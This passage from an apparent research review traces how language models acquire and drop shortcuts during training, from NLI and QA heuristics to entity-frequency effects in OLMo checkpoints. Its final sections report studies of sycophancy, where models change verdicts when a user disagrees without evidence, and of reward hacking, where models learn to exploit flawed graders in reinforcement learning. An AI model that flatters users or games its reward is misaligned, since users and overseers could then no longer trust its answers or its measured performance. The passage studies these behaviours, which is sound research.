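| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

A model that always follows the shortcut scores 50% on HANS, so these figures make the models look better than they were. If BERT-base was correct on every pair where the shortcut works, its accuracy on the other pairs was only 25%. The same calculation gives 54% for RoBERTa-large.

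Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to a few exceptions in the training data. Only 727 training pairs had a first sentence that contained every word of the second but did not imply it. When the researchers removed such pairs and others with high word overlap, 6.4% of the data in total, most pretrained models did no better on HANS than guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. Pretraining had therefore helped the models learn from rare examples that contradict the shortcut, but had not made them immune to it.

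The timing also fits this explanation. The training loss on minority examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, so these examples kept pushing the model away from the shortcut long after average accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy on new minority examples rose until about the tenth epoch, so the model was not just memorising the ones it trained on. Barsbey and colleagues saw almost no benefit from extra training, but their networks had already fitted every training example.

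The number of exceptions a model needs depends on the task. Pretraining and longer fine-tuning helped much less than on HANS when models were tested on whether two sentences with the same words in a different order are paraphrases. The training data contained 247 comparable exceptions, and this task was harder to learn. Even after training directly on nearly 12,000 examples like those in the test, the models reached only about 90% accuracy, whereas the same number of HANS examples quickly brought them to 100%.

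### When one shortcut overtakes another

A model can also shift from one shortcut to another. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on reading-comprehension questions that could be answered correctly using any of several shortcuts. During training, they tested the models on questions where only one of the shortcuts worked.

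When the answer was a phrase in a passage, the models mainly learned to look in the first sentence. Their scores on questions where this worked rose sharply within a few hundred steps. The models also used two other shortcuts to some extent, matching words in the question and looking for the right type of name, but their scores on questions where those worked stayed lower.

On multiple-choice questions, the models at first did better when the correct option was the one that shared the most words with the passage and question. By the end of training, they did better when a single word in an option, such as "and" in one dataset, indicated the answer. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that pretrained models can already detect shared words, but need hundreds of training steps to learn which word correlates with the answer in a dataset. A researcher who tracked only word overlap might conclude that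 the models were becoming less biased.

A separate experiment varied the agreement rate, p, to find the value at which BERT did equally well whether or not a shortcut worked. This was 0.3 for the first sentence, 0.2 for the telltale word and 0.1 for word overlap. These values are surprisingly low. With four options, even an uninformative overlap cue would be right about 25% of the time, so at p = 0.1 the cue was misleading. Questions where overlap works may be easier, in which case equal scores are not good evidence that a model has stopped using the shortcut.

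### Suppressing an early strategy

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened during BERT's pretraining to test whether an early strategy holds back others. BERT learns by filling in hidden words. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, its loss dropped steeply as some attention heads, which pass information between words, began to focus on grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. The model then learned to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

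The researchers then penalised attention to grammatically related words, and the model learned another strategy instead, starting at around step 6,000. When the penalty lasted throughout training, the loss after 100,000 steps was 2.02, compared with 1.77 in ordinary training, and accuracy on the grammar test was 67% instead of 74%. When the penalty lasted only for the first 3,000 steps, the loss was 1.75, slightly better than in ordinary training. When it continued well past step 6,000, the sudden rise in grammatical attention no longer occurred after the penalty ended.

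So an early strategy can compete with another, and the timing of an intervention can determine which one a model learns. But grammatical attention is not a shortcut, since the model needed it to handle grammar. The benefit of briefly suppressing it was also small, and was no longer significant after longer training.

### Pretraining checkpoints of recent models

BERT and Pythia are small and old by current standards. Studies that follow shortcuts through the training of newer language models depend on intermediate checkpoints, which still only a few developers publish.

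*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question. It tests models on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model can answer by choosing the country that appeared more often in its training data, the one in a particular position in the question, or the one that is actually larger. Frequency works as a shortcut because countries with larger areas tend to appear more often in the text (the correlation is 0.62 on a logarithmic scale). Position is uninformative because the test presents every pair in both orders.

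At each checkpoint, the researchers predicted the model's answers from these three factors, then measured how much worse the prediction became without each one. In the OLMo-2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion parameters, frequency mattered most at first, followed by position. The 32-billion-parameter model started to use the countries' actual sizes after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The two smaller models never did and kept choosing by position.

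Chan and colleagues extended the test of the largest model to nine comparisons, such as people's birth years, and asked for both the larger and the smaller value in each. At the first checkpoint, name frequency was the main factor in the model's answers to 15 of the 18 versions, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. At this stage, the model evidently chose the more frequent name whether or not it was likely to be correct.

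To test the cause, they trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus some correct comparisons. When comparisons made up 0.1% of the data, the models went through all three stages. At 0.01% or less they never learned the task, and at 1% they skipped the position stage. When the researchers chose text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the frequency stage weakened and the models learned the task sooner. Without that change, even late in training, the models were somewhat more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country, so the shortcut had faded but not disappeared.

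Unlearning of this kind may not be stable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a series of sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model got 81% of these final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. It switched back and forth similarly on other tests, such as puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Smaller models often followed the simple pattern throughout training.

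Measurement noise is an unlikely explanation for the swings, because the same checkpoints had stable scores on standard tests. One more training step barely changed the answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The training data were in random order, so there was no deliberate change in the mix. Wen and colleagues propose that simple and general strategies compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training determine which one the model uses. As evidence, they showed that they could keep a model on either strategy by continuing its training on data selected to favour it.

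These patterns occur in the prompt, and nobody knows how often continuing one gives the right next word in the training text, so the experiment can't show whether the models relied on them too much during pretraining. But it shows that one good score on conflict examples is weak evidence that a model has permanently unlearned a shortcut.

### Agreeing with the user

A user's opinion can also act as a shortcut. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied this in 741 checkpoints of 30 open models. They list only seven comparable studies of related behaviour during training, none with more than about 60 checkpoints. In their test, the model appears to have already judged an action as wrong or acceptable, and the user then disagrees without offering any evidence. They measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after this disagreement than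 after a neutral remark.

Most models already gave in to users before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In OLMo-3 7B, the increase in changed verdicts grew from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when examples of instructions entered the training data. In Apertus 8B, the increase stayed low until fine-tuning on example answers raised it from 10 to 27 points. Post-training made some models more likely to give in and others less, with a median change of 11 points.

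These averages don't show which questions a model gives in to the user on, and those questions changed. The pattern across questions before post-training poorly predicted the pattern in the released model, which mostly formed during post-training. Two models trained from the same base could give in on quite different questions. A model whose average stayed constant may therefore have stopped following the user on some questions and started on others.

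### Reward hacking during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the grader has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. Only a few studies measure how reward hacking changes during training, and they find that it often grows instead of fading.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks cases where a grader starts crediting a model with meeting a criterion. The share of this new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% on medical tasks and from 63% to 75% on science tasks, then levelled off. The rise on medical tasks was similar for models of three sizes.

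The exploit may also appear late. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) counts a loophole as exploited only when its use rises at least 5 percentage points above the level before training. In one check, the grader accepted every answer that lacked the required formatting. The model began to exploit this around step 150 of 300, after the grader had accepted about 300 such answers. According to *SimHack* (2026), a model that hacks more often before training does not necessarily reach the point of hacking in most of its answers sooner. The order of the prompts, the number of answers sampled and the learning rate affect the timing.

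The late start makes sense because training can't reward an exploit until the model produces it, whereas in supervised learning the shortcut is in the data from the first step. Once the model has found a loophole that is always rewarded, training resembles the p = 1 case, where no example penalises the shortcut.
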